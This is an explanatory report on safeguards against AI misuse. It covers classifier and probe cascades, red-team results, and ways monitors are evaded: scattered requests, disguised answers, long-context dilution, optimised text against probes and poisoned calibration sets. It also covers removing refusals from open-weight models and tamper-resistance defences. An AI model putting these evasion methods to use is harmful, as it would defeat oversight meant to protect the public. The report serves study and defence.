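A provider can save computation by running a lightweight check on every conversation and a more intensive one only on those the first check flags. Anthropic has built such a system for its Claude models, using a linear probe as the first check. The probe works because much of a model's information about harm forms activation patterns so simple that even a single neuron can be a fairly good detector.

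### Turning written rules into a monitor

The first version, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers*, had no probe. They designed it to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field. An untrained person trying to make a chemical weapon would need reliable answers to a long series of questions, so a method that nearly always works is much more dangerous than a prompt that works once.

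The system used two classifiers. One checked the user's input, and the other checked the model's reply token by token and could stop it partway. Both were language models that Anthropic had fine-tuned on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with buying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training wrote examples of both kinds, and the researchers added variety by translating, rewording and disguising them. To cover a new danger, they can change the list and generate new examples.

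Anthropic then invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 of them actively took part, spending an estimated 4,700 hours in total. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six questions across all their reports.

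Partial success of this kind helps an attacker less than it seems to. If an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer on each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a similar model. A real attacker could try again or fill gaps from other sources, so the actual protection would be weaker.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable. An improved version, covering only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. It cut the success rate of automatically generated attacks from 86% to under 5%. However, the red-teamers, the people invited to attack the system, spent their thousands of hours on the prototype and did not test the improved version. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's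 wider range of weapons, it wrongly refused about 1.7% of traffic.

### Judging the request and the reply together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes further attacks that exposed a weakness in using separate classifiers for input and output. An attacker could scatter pieces of a request through harmless material so that the input looked innocent. The attacker could also have the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent to an output classifier that had not seen the request.

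These tricks make the model less capable. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74% to 32%, and another lowered it to 49%. The difference worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that weakens the model less.

Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which checks the reply together with the request while the model is still writing. A coded answer is easier to recognise when the classifier also has the instructions for the code. But monitoring then took 50% more compute, because a larger classifier had to process the replies.

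### Why a cheap first check saves so much

The researchers recovered this cost, and much more, with a two-stage cascade. A cheap classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a better classifier. The average cost per exchange is

c₁ + s × c₂,

where c₁ is the cost of the first check, c₂ the cost of the second, and s the share of traffic that the first check passes on.

Suppose the second check costs one unit per exchange. Using it on 1,000 exchanges costs 1,000 units. In Anthropic's first cascade, the first check cost about a third as much and passed on about 10% of traffic, which gives

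1,000 × (0.333 + 0.10 × 1) = 433 units.

More than three-quarters of that is now the cost of the first check, so a cheaper second check would save little. A linear probe costs almost nothing, and in the final system it passed on about 5.5% of traffic:

1,000 × (0 + 0.055 × 1) = 55 units.

This is about one-eighth of the compute used by the first cascade, which matches the saving Cunningham and colleagues report. The final system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. A newer second-stage classifier alone cut compute to a third, so part of the total reduction didn't come from cascading.

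Many false alarms from the first check are acceptable because each one only leads to a check by a second classifier. Missed attacks are more serious because they never reach the second classifier. The provider therefore has to make the first check sensitive, even if most of what it flags is harmless.

### Reusing what the model has already computed

A probe is so cheap because the protected model computes the activations anyway. Take a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A probe that uses all of them multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results, which takes about

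2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000

operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations per token, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

The probe's training labels described whole exchanges, but the probe has to score a reply while the model is writing it. A harmful reply may begin with a harmless paragraph, and a probe trained to flag every token in that reply would learn to flag harmless openings too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight to the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not stop a reply. Each change lowered the attack success rate, and the two together lowered it most.

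They compared the probe with two separate classifiers on about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, with every detector set to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe. It did better than the smaller classifier and almost as well as the larger one, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. But the probe raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests, so chemists and biologists would notice it more than other users.

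The probe and the larger classifier worked much better together than either did alone. Combining the two classifiers helped less, because they tended to make the same mistakes. If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of attacks escape both. If they always miss the same attacks, 10% do. The errors of the probe and the classifier were not fully independent, but they were more independent than those of the two classifiers. For suspicious exchanges, the final system combines their scores as

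final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.

The errors may differ because a separate classifier has to interpret the text itself, while the probe uses the protected model's interpretation. A model has to work out what a coded request means before it can answer it, and its activations may then reveal the meaning. This would help most when the protected model is more capable than the classifier. It will not always help, since earlier tests found that activations carried little usable signal of harm in Yoruba and Zulu.

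### What red-teamers still found

The table compares the four systems. An attack counts as a serious flaw if it obtained answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Relative cost | Serious flaws found | Flaws per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
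| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues emphasise that the final system refuses 0.05% of traffic, compared with 0.38% in the 2025 paper. Their own version of the older design refused 0.073%, so most of that improvement came before the cascade and the probe. The final system refuses slightly more traffic than the cascade without a probe.

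The evidence for greater robustness is weaker than the evidence for lower cost. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious flaw, after 30 hours of work. At the oldest system's rate, they would have found about 3.7 on average, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed some of the questions and rewards over time. The final system is probably at least as robust as the oldest one, but the counts are too small to show that it is several times more robust.

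No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Experts working outside the reward programme did find some for the cascade without a probe, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its experts had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. The effort required had grown, though, from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two tests of biological safeguards on models released six months apart.

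Providers differ widely in how well they protect their models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests that the research organisation FAR.AI ran on four leading models under identical conditions in July 2026. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each breached for less than $300.

Protection also varies by subject. A classifier trained on weapons is not designed to stop a request for help with fraud. AISI found jailbreaks much more easily outside biology, and some harmful requests needed no jailbreak. Extending the same protection to every kind of harm would be difficult. Many subjects have more legitimate uses than biological weapons do, so a strict classifier would block more harmless requests.

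The classifiers also depend on examples of attacks. Sharma and colleagues trained them on new attacks that a model had invented from descriptions of known ones, and adding more kinds of disguise generally improved them. The classifiers generalised beyond the tricks in their training data, since the 5,681 attempts in the automatic test used other techniques. But the scattered requests and disguised answers got through until red-teamers found them, so a provider has to keep looking for new attacks.

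### Long inputs, crafted inputs and updates

Google has tested probes for a different danger, requests for hacking help. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that a simple probe missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long inputs, most of them close to a million tokens. The probe averaged its scores over the whole input, so a short attack barely changed the result. If 50 harmful tokens score 10 each and the other 899,950 score −1, the average is about −0.999. The researchers' preferred probe instead uses the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens, which is 10 in this example. It missed only 3% of the long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of long harmless inputs. Relying on the highest scores takes careful design, because another probe that did so flagged 82% of the harmless inputs.

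Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade, in which the probe passed the 8% of cases where its result was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model. The cascade made fewer errors than Gemini alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the evidence for the gain in accuracy is weaker than the evidence for the saving. Google has used the findings to put probes into public versions of Gemini.

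The preferred probe still missed 42% of hacking requests that another model had rewritten to hide their purpose, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. The researchers say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) describes a more direct test, on prompt injections. A program with full access to a small Qwen model searched for added text that would lower a probe's score while the model still followed the injected instruction. The added text reduced the share of injections that the probe caught from 100% to 48%. A separate text classifier caught fewer injections without the added text, but its share fell only from 62.5% to 60%. This supports using the two together, although the program was not also trying to fool the classifier. Outsiders can't run this search directly on a hosted model because they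 can't see its activations.

Probes can fail without any attack when a provider updates the model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept probes unchanged through 16 updates of public models. They had set each probe to flag 1% of harmless prompts, but after the worst update the rate was 15%. The scores had shifted relative to the fixed threshold, but the probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before, so a test that only measures ranking would miss the failure.

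A provider can correct the threshold by scoring a stored set of harmless prompts with the new model, but it has to protect that set from tampering. When Shire and Kim replaced 10 prompts in a set of 1,000 with well-chosen harmful ones, the new threshold was so high that the probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts, even though they hadn't changed the model or the probe.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

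Because classifiers are separate from the model's weights, a provider can offer the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

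Fable's classifiers block high-risk hacking tasks and most biology research (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The user then gets an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology. A false alarm therefore usually leaves the user with a somewhat worse answer rather than none, which makes a strict classifier easier to accept.

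In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that it deliberately made the classifiers of an earlier version, Fable 5, strict enough to block many requests that were probably harmless. An attack that gets slightly past the classifier then tends to reach only these requests. Anthropic also says that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

Separate safeguards are also quick to change. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the US government restricted access to the model. Within three weeks, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests. In August, the company loosened the biology safeguards and cut the number of blocks by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology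 safeguards*). Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests. Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust, but fewer blocks alone don't show this.

The classifiers and the probe work only while the provider runs the model. They are extra software on the provider's computers, so users can't switch them off. Even so, a programming error in the prototype let red-teamers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. Anyone who obtained Fable's weights could run the model without its classifiers and would then have something very close to Mythos. AISI notes that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can already run it without such safeguards.

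## Removing refusals from models that anyone can download

Without a provider's classifiers, an open-weight model's main safeguard is its own tendency to refuse. Many people remove this tendency and share the altered models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a September 2026 survey by 10a Labs, counted these models and the applications that use them.

### Counting the altered models

10a Labs searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, for repositories from January 2024 to early March 2026. A repository is a page of files that can hold a model, a copy of one or a dataset. The researchers used 55 search terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and also went through everything 15 prolific publishers had posted. GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 candidates and rejected 30% as irrelevant. The rest included 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 repackaged copies, along with a few hundred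 merged models and malicious datasets.

People who repackage a model usually compress it by storing each weight with fewer bits, so that it runs on an ordinary computer. There were 2.4 repackaged copies for every original, and three accounts had made 52% of the copies. A website that deletes an original therefore leaves most versions available. Acting against the few large repackagers would affect more models, although copies can survive on other accounts and websites.

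Before November 2025, people published about 89 new altered models a month. A free tool then reduced the work to a single command, and over the next four and a half months people published about 338 a month. A little over half of the new models were made with the tool. The number made in other ways also seems to have grown, to roughly 155 a month, unless many publishers used the tool without mentioning it. The descriptions of 21% of the originals did not indicate the technique.

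The survey also covered GitHub, where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an altered model. General chatbots made up 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. The survey classed 411 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, a category that covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also any content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. The other 75% could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. GitHub users give stars to projects they like or want to find again. The applications had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each, so most probably have few users.

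Applications began to multiply before the tool existed. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, when a service that installs a model with one command was maturing. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention this service, while 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. 10a Labs concludes that easy installation matters more than the number of altered models. The timing fits that conclusion, but the survey doesn't compare these applications with ones built on unaltered models, which may have grown just as fast.

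The keyword search would have missed models with innocent names and descriptions, and it did not cover private repositories or Chinese sharing websites. GitHub also shows at most 1,000 results per search, which cut off the results for common Chinese, Japanese and Korean terms. GPT-5 may have wrongly rejected some models and wrongly accepted others, such as models falsely advertised as uncensored. 10a Labs did not check GPT-5's decisions against human ones, so the error rate is unknown. GPT-5 rejected 30% of the candidates, but that figure reflects the imprecision of the search, not GPT-5's error rate. Altered models also vary in how much they still refuse. In a 2025 study that the survey cites, they complied with 74% of unsafe requests.

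### Use by criminals

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for models that a keyword search would miss. They couldn't test every model, because Hugging Face hosted more than 700,000 language models by June 2024, and installing them one after another, at ten minutes each, would take over 13 years. Instead, they mapped which models and datasets came from which others. A model fine-tuned on a dataset of toxic answers probably gives such answers too, even if its description doesn't say so.

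Lin and colleagues started from 1,218 known uncensored models and used a program to identify 11,598 among 17,104. They tested 84 of the 11,598 at random and all were uncensored, so probably fewer than 4% are wrongly labelled. The test doesn't show how many uncensored models the program missed. The total isn't comparable with the 3,471 in the later survey, because Lin and colleagues count any model without safeguards. Their most popular example, a base model with over 19 million downloads, never had any.

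Researchers traced uncensored models to 52 web applications, 229 applications on GitHub and 32 listings on three underground forums. The listings mostly concerned sexual role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced forum members gave newcomers instructions for building cheap replacements for the chatbots that other criminals sell. This is good evidence that criminals use such models, but it doesn't show how much more damage the models let them do. The harm is clearer for images. According to Bengio and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

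### What a misuser gains

Removing a model's refusals gives misusers access to what it already knows and can do, but adds no knowledge or skill. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites two studies that support this. ("Abliteration" is the popular name for permanently removing a refusal direction.) In one, removing refusals raised compliance with unsafe requests from 10% to 47%, but raised the score on a security task only from 46% to 50%. In the other, altered programming models agreed to insert security flaws into code, but their success rate depended on their size.

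The risk therefore depends on how capable the model is and on what people can already get elsewhere. OpenAI examined both before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars for computing. They first used reinforcement learning to bring refusals close to zero, which left the model's other abilities intact. They then trained it on biology and hacking, so they tested more than refusal removal.

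On one biology test, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer, while the retrained model scored higher than human experts. Both fell far short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Overall, the retrained model did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach "High" in biology, chemistry or hacking.

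Wallace and colleagues also found that on most biology tests another open-weight model already scored as well as gpt-oss-120b, or nearly as well. They did not give the other models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. This strengthens the case that gpt-oss-120b added little. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so many small increases can add up to a large one even if every developer truthfully reports that its own model adds little.

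Open-weight models have become much more capable since then. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average and all 32 in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at hacking, averaged 11 steps, and the best American models averaged 28.5 with their safeguards switched off. The testers conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once someone gives it initial access, though the simulation had no active defenders. In a separate test of 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target, while the best models did so in about half.

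Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks in these tests, so nobody had to remove its refusals. Refusals are also patchy in biology. In *BioTIER* (2026), gpt-oss-120b had the best result of any open-weight model and refused 47% of risky biological requests, while DeepSeek-V3.1 refused under 6%. Removing refusals gives a misuser little if the model seldom refuses. It would matter more for a model like Beam, from the American company Reflection AI. According to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam declines or redirects 89% of harmful requests and answers 82% of harmless ones. These refusal rates come from different tests, so they are not directly comparable.

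### Training a model to resist tampering

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tried to make safeguards survive fine-tuning. Their method, TAR, repeatedly simulates a fine-tuning attack during training and adjusts the model so that it would still be safe after the attack. They report that the safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of harmful fine-tuning.

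A later method, SEAM, tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Let g be the gradient of the model's error on harmful answers and h the gradient of its error on ordinary text. A training step of size η that makes harmful answers more likely changes the error on ordinary text by approximately

−η(g · h).

SEAM trains the model so that g and h point in opposite directions. Their product is then negative, so the error on ordinary text rises and the attacker gets a less capable model.

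Neither kind of protection has lasted. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that other researchers have consistently undone existing defences within several hundred training steps or fewer, and that earlier tests found TAR made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse "unlearning", which tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model.

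An attacker may not need to fine-tune a model to remove its refusals. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) removed refusal directions from models protected by TAR or SEAM, two defenses against fine-tuning. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of harmful requests.

| Protection | BeaverTails, before | BeaverTails, after | AdvBench, before | AdvBench, after |
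|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 13% | 85% | 5% | 97% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% | 0% | 96% |
| TAR | 5% | 26% | 4% | 62% |

These rates are high partly because the researchers produced as many as 96 versions of each altered model and counted a request as answered if any version answered it. A single version chosen at random usually did much worse. But when they picked ten versions by testing them on other requests, they still got 85% of the full effect on average. TAR clearly offers some protection, but it's uncertain how much, because on a third set of requests the paper gives success rates of both 33% and 77% for what appears to be the same attack.

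TAR and SEAM guard against an attacker who teaches the model something harmful. An attacker who removes refusals does not need to do that, because the model learned much of the relevant knowledge in pretraining. Kuo and colleagues also propose training the model to refuse even during simulated removal of a refusal direction. This defence lowered the success rates of their attacks by 10 to 20 percentage points.

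### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model can't reveal what it never learned, so O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the data before training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was 8% to 9% of the documents. This did not noticeably reduce the models' other abilities. They measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on harmless topics close to biological weapons. They had to revise this test first, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%.

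They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered subjects. After 10,000 steps, over ten times as many as earlier defences had withstood, the filtered models still performed much worse on those subjects than an unfiltered one. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, which quickly undid a defence added after pretraining, did not undo the effect of filtering either. However, the attack took only 17 hours on two processors, and a well-funded attacker could do much more fine-tuning.

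Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone supplies. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer before each question, the filtered models did well. A further defence that disrupts a model's activations on harmful text prevented this, but no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. They point out that a person who can find such passages can also read them, so the model may add little. But it could help more if it can combine and explain many passages that its user doesn't understand.

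Filtering out only part of the relevant data seems to achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biological data in gpt-oss's pretraining. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that had the full amount, and found no clear difference in biology. Bengio and colleagues consider filtering more promising for complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than for simple ones, such as writing offensive text. Removing the programming knowledge that helps with hacking would take away much of a model's value, because that knowledge has so many legitimate uses.

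Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, question whether filtering explains the resistance, because developers can make a model slower to fine-tune without removing any knowledge. Suppose a model's output depends only on the product of two weights. The model behaves the same whether they are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1. But raising the second weight by 0.01 changes the product from 1 to 1.01 in the first case and to 1.1 in the second. Rescaling pairs of weights this way can therefore make a model learn faster or slower.

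When Rosati and colleagues rescaled the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*, it learned biology questions more slowly than the filtered one. They also rescaled the filtered model to learn faster. After 293 training steps, it answered 69% of the training questions correctly, the same as the unfiltered model without rescaling. On new questions, the unfiltered model scored 60%, the filtered model 45%, and the rescaled filtered model 54%, so rescaling closed more than half of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. Rosati and colleagues call the original result an artefact and suggest that filtering may add little or no resistance. The remaining gap suggests that it does add some, although they ran each test only three times, and for far fewer steps than the original attack. They make a stronger case mathematically, showing that removing information cannot by itself guarantee that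 a model will relearn slowly.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. The table shows how much medical text each model then needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

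| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering and later unlearning | Filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 tokens | 170,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 tokens | 170,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 tokens | 160,000 | 1.58 million |
| 1 billion | 100,000 tokens | 150,000 | 2.09 million |

Suppression became more effective as the models grew, while the other two methods did not. In the largest model, it increased the amount of text an attacker needed by a factor of 20, to 2.09 million tokens. That is still only about a ten-thousandth of the model's pretraining data, so an attacker with suitable documents could easily train on that much. Suppression also made the models somewhat worse at biology, since the two subjects overlap.

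The filtered models in this experiment recovered after 100,000 tokens of training, while those in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 305 million, probably mainly because the two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by quickly picking up their vocabulary and style, but to answer questions about particular facts, it must have learned those facts.

### Building refusal into pretraining

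In safety pretraining, a developer filters unsafe text, rewrites some of it as educational or cautionary material, labels harmful passages and includes examples of refusals during pretraining, instead of relying on refusals added at the end of training. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, removed a refusal direction from several versions of a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The version trained with all four methods still refused most of 50 harmful requests. A version trained with only filtering and rewriting had refused the most requests before the removal, but refused far fewer afterwards.

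The experiment involved no fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how many training steps this protection would withstand. The attack may also have been weak, because it had no effect on an ordinary Qwen3 model in the same study, although other researchers have removed refusals from Qwen3 models. Newer models are not consistently harder to alter. Young compared five pairs of older and newer releases after the removal of refusal directions, and refusal in the newer model ranged from 1 percentage point lower to 37 points higher than in the older one.

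### Wrong answers after tampering

Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, accepts that attackers will remove refusals and tries to make the resulting answers useless. The method trains a model to behave normally until someone removes its refusal direction, and to give plausible but wrong answers afterwards. To show how this is possible, Russinovich ran a harmless experiment, training a model to begin certain replies with a meaningless marker only while the software simulated the removal of the refusal direction. The trained model wrote the marker in 0.55% of replies normally and in 99.98% after the direction was removed. In a model trained without the simulation, removing the direction suppressed the marker instead.

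For the real defence, the model learned to falsify one critical detail in answers about chemical and biological hazards. The method met its targets on seven of eight models. Once their refusals were removed, a judging model found that 51% to 90% of their answers contained a flaw that would make the procedure fail as written, compared with 2% to 45% for the same models without the defence. Before any tampering, the protected models refused about as often as the originals and kept their general abilities.

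Russinovich then tried to repair one altered model, Qwen3-14B, by fine-tuning it on correct but harmless examples. The share of fatally flawed answers fell from 83% to 60% after 300 steps and to 42% after 3,000, compared with 20% for an altered model that never had the defence. These figures overstate the recovery, because the answers mostly became vaguer. The share of critical details they got right stayed at about 16%, compared with 52% for the model without the defence.

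Outside information weakened the defence more. After fine-tuning on 100 answers from another altered model, only 30% of the defended model's answers had fatal flaws, and the share of correct details rose to 38%. An attacker who has such a model could also use it directly, so the defence protects much less when comparable undefended models are available.

Attackers can also ask the same question many times and keep the most common version of each detail. Suppose a model gives the right oven temperature for bread in 40 of 100 recipes. The most common temperature will be right if the other 60 recipes give many different ones, but wrong if they all give the same one. With 64 answers to each request, this method recovered a complete procedure for 8% of requests to Qwen3-14B and 63% of requests to Qwen3.5-27B, so the protection varies greatly between models.

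The defence can only protect new models, because an attacker who can get the original version has no reason to use the protected one. It also does nothing against cleverly worded requests that get past the refusals, because the model then answers as accurately as usual.

The defence also creates risks. Some people use altered models for legitimate work because the originals refuse too much, and they might receive confident falsehoods without knowing that the defence exists. A wrong chemical procedure can also be more dangerous than the right one. An audit found a possible increase in hazard in 6.9% of the protected models' answers, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed answers from unprotected models. Russinovich says that developers would have to disclose the defence, and that producing false answers that are reliably safe remains unsolved.

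## Comparing the cases by size, search cost and access

One neuron, one direction, 38 tokens, 250 documents and one small model are hard to compare because the units differ. Bits provide a common unit. Choosing between two equally likely options takes one bit, so choosing among N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits.

### The shortest program that reaches a score

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure how much information someone has to add to a model before it does a task well enough. They imagine a computer program that can use the model's weights for free, and they count only the length of the program, including any prompt, training examples or added weights it contains. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, the task complexity is

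C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ },

the length of the shortest program P that reaches the target. No general method can compute this minimum, so the researchers tried many programs and kept the shortest that reached each score. All their figures are therefore upper limits. They treated standard software libraries as free, and used the model itself to compress the prompts and examples.

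Without help, the base models solved between 3% and 30% of a set of school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72%. The script that runs the model takes up roughly 2,800 to 3,700 of those bits, which leaves at most about 1,500 for the prompt or examples. A program of similar length raised a smaller model's score for translating English into French from 23 to 34 on a common 100-point scale.

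The best scores required much longer programs. Olmo3-7B needed about 0.6 megabytes to reach its highest maths score and 3 megabytes for following instructions. SmolLM3, a model with three billion parameters, needed about 6 gigabytes for maths. After post-training, both models scored higher and improved little further with programs longer than about a kilobyte.

The gigabyte figure probably overstates how large the program needs to be. Six gigabytes is about the size of SmolLM3, so the program seems to have contained a complete retrained copy. By the researchers' figures, the compressed maths training data is only about 4 megabytes, and a program could in principle repeat the training from that. The drop after post-training is also partly due to the choice of tests, since the post-training data for both models included material for the same two tasks. Post-training still clearly makes a model's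 abilities much easier to reach.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis and its critics

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues turned a base model into a capable assistant with 1,000 examples. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge and abilities come almost entirely from pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use. Lin and colleagues found more direct evidence for this by showing that assistant training mainly changes the words a model uses for style and refusal.

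Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, call it "at best, an over-simplification". They fine-tuned base models on up to 10,000 examples per task. Errors of format mostly disappeared after 100 examples, but errors of reasoning kept falling as they added more. Accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as

P ∝ D^(1/b),

where b is a constant for each model and task. There was no point at which a small set of examples had taught the model everything.

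They also compared two versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, one trained on the 1,000 general examples from the 2023 study and the other on 1,000 maths problems. The first solved 15% of the test problems and the second 47%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to those problems, it preferred the first model's in 84% of cases. Researchers who rely on such comparisons can therefore mistake a helpful style for ability.

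Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis needs a target score. A half-kilobyte program brought Olmo3-32B to 72% on the maths problems. A program about 275 times as long brought it to 78%, and even longer ones barely helped. On this view, the critics are right that the last few points require a much longer program, but a short one can still reach a slightly lower score. The two groups' results are compatible, and much of their dispute is about what "superficial" should mean.

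For misuse, it matters more whether training brings out behaviour a model could already produce or adds something new. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the training method doesn't determine which happens. Imitating good examples can teach a model things it would never have written, while reinforcement learning with tight limits may only make existing behaviour more frequent. The Alibaba experiments fit this, since DAPO, which is loosely limited, improved more than SimpleRL and sometimes promoted tokens that were very unlikely under the base model.

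Refusal clearly takes little effort to change. A base model can already write both a refusal and an answer, so an intervention only has to change which one the model starts writing. An attacker who wants a model to do something it has never learned faces a much larger task.

### The cases in bits

The sizes in this comparison are rough estimates calculated from published figures, not results the researchers report. The estimates exclude the software that applies each change, which would add a few thousand bits.

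The largest model in the experiments by Kazemi and colleagues has just over two million neurons of the relevant type. Specifying one of them takes log₂ 2,000,000 ≈ 21 bits. Storing its new value as a 16-bit number brings the total to 37 bits, less than a computer uses for five letters of text. An attacker needs less information when more neurons would work, so in the Qwen model where any of three would do, the choice takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 fewer bits.

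A direction in a model with 4,096 activations per layer takes 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, or about 8 kilobytes. One direction is enough to control safety refusals in many models. Wang and colleagues tried five directions on other refusals, which would take about 40 kilobytes, but even these were not enough.

For the token swaps, the description has to state both where the changes are and what they are. Choosing 38 positions out of 1,000 takes about 229 bits. In *Sparse but Critical*, most of the new tokens were among the base model's top three, so choosing each one takes about log₂ 3 bits:

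229 + 38 × 1.6 ≈ 290 bits.

The swaps take about 300 bits to specify, and every answer needs a new set. After about 220 answers, the swaps take more information in total to specify than the direction does. The stronger DAPO model needed 280 changes in answers of about 3,600 tokens, or roughly 1,900 bits per answer.

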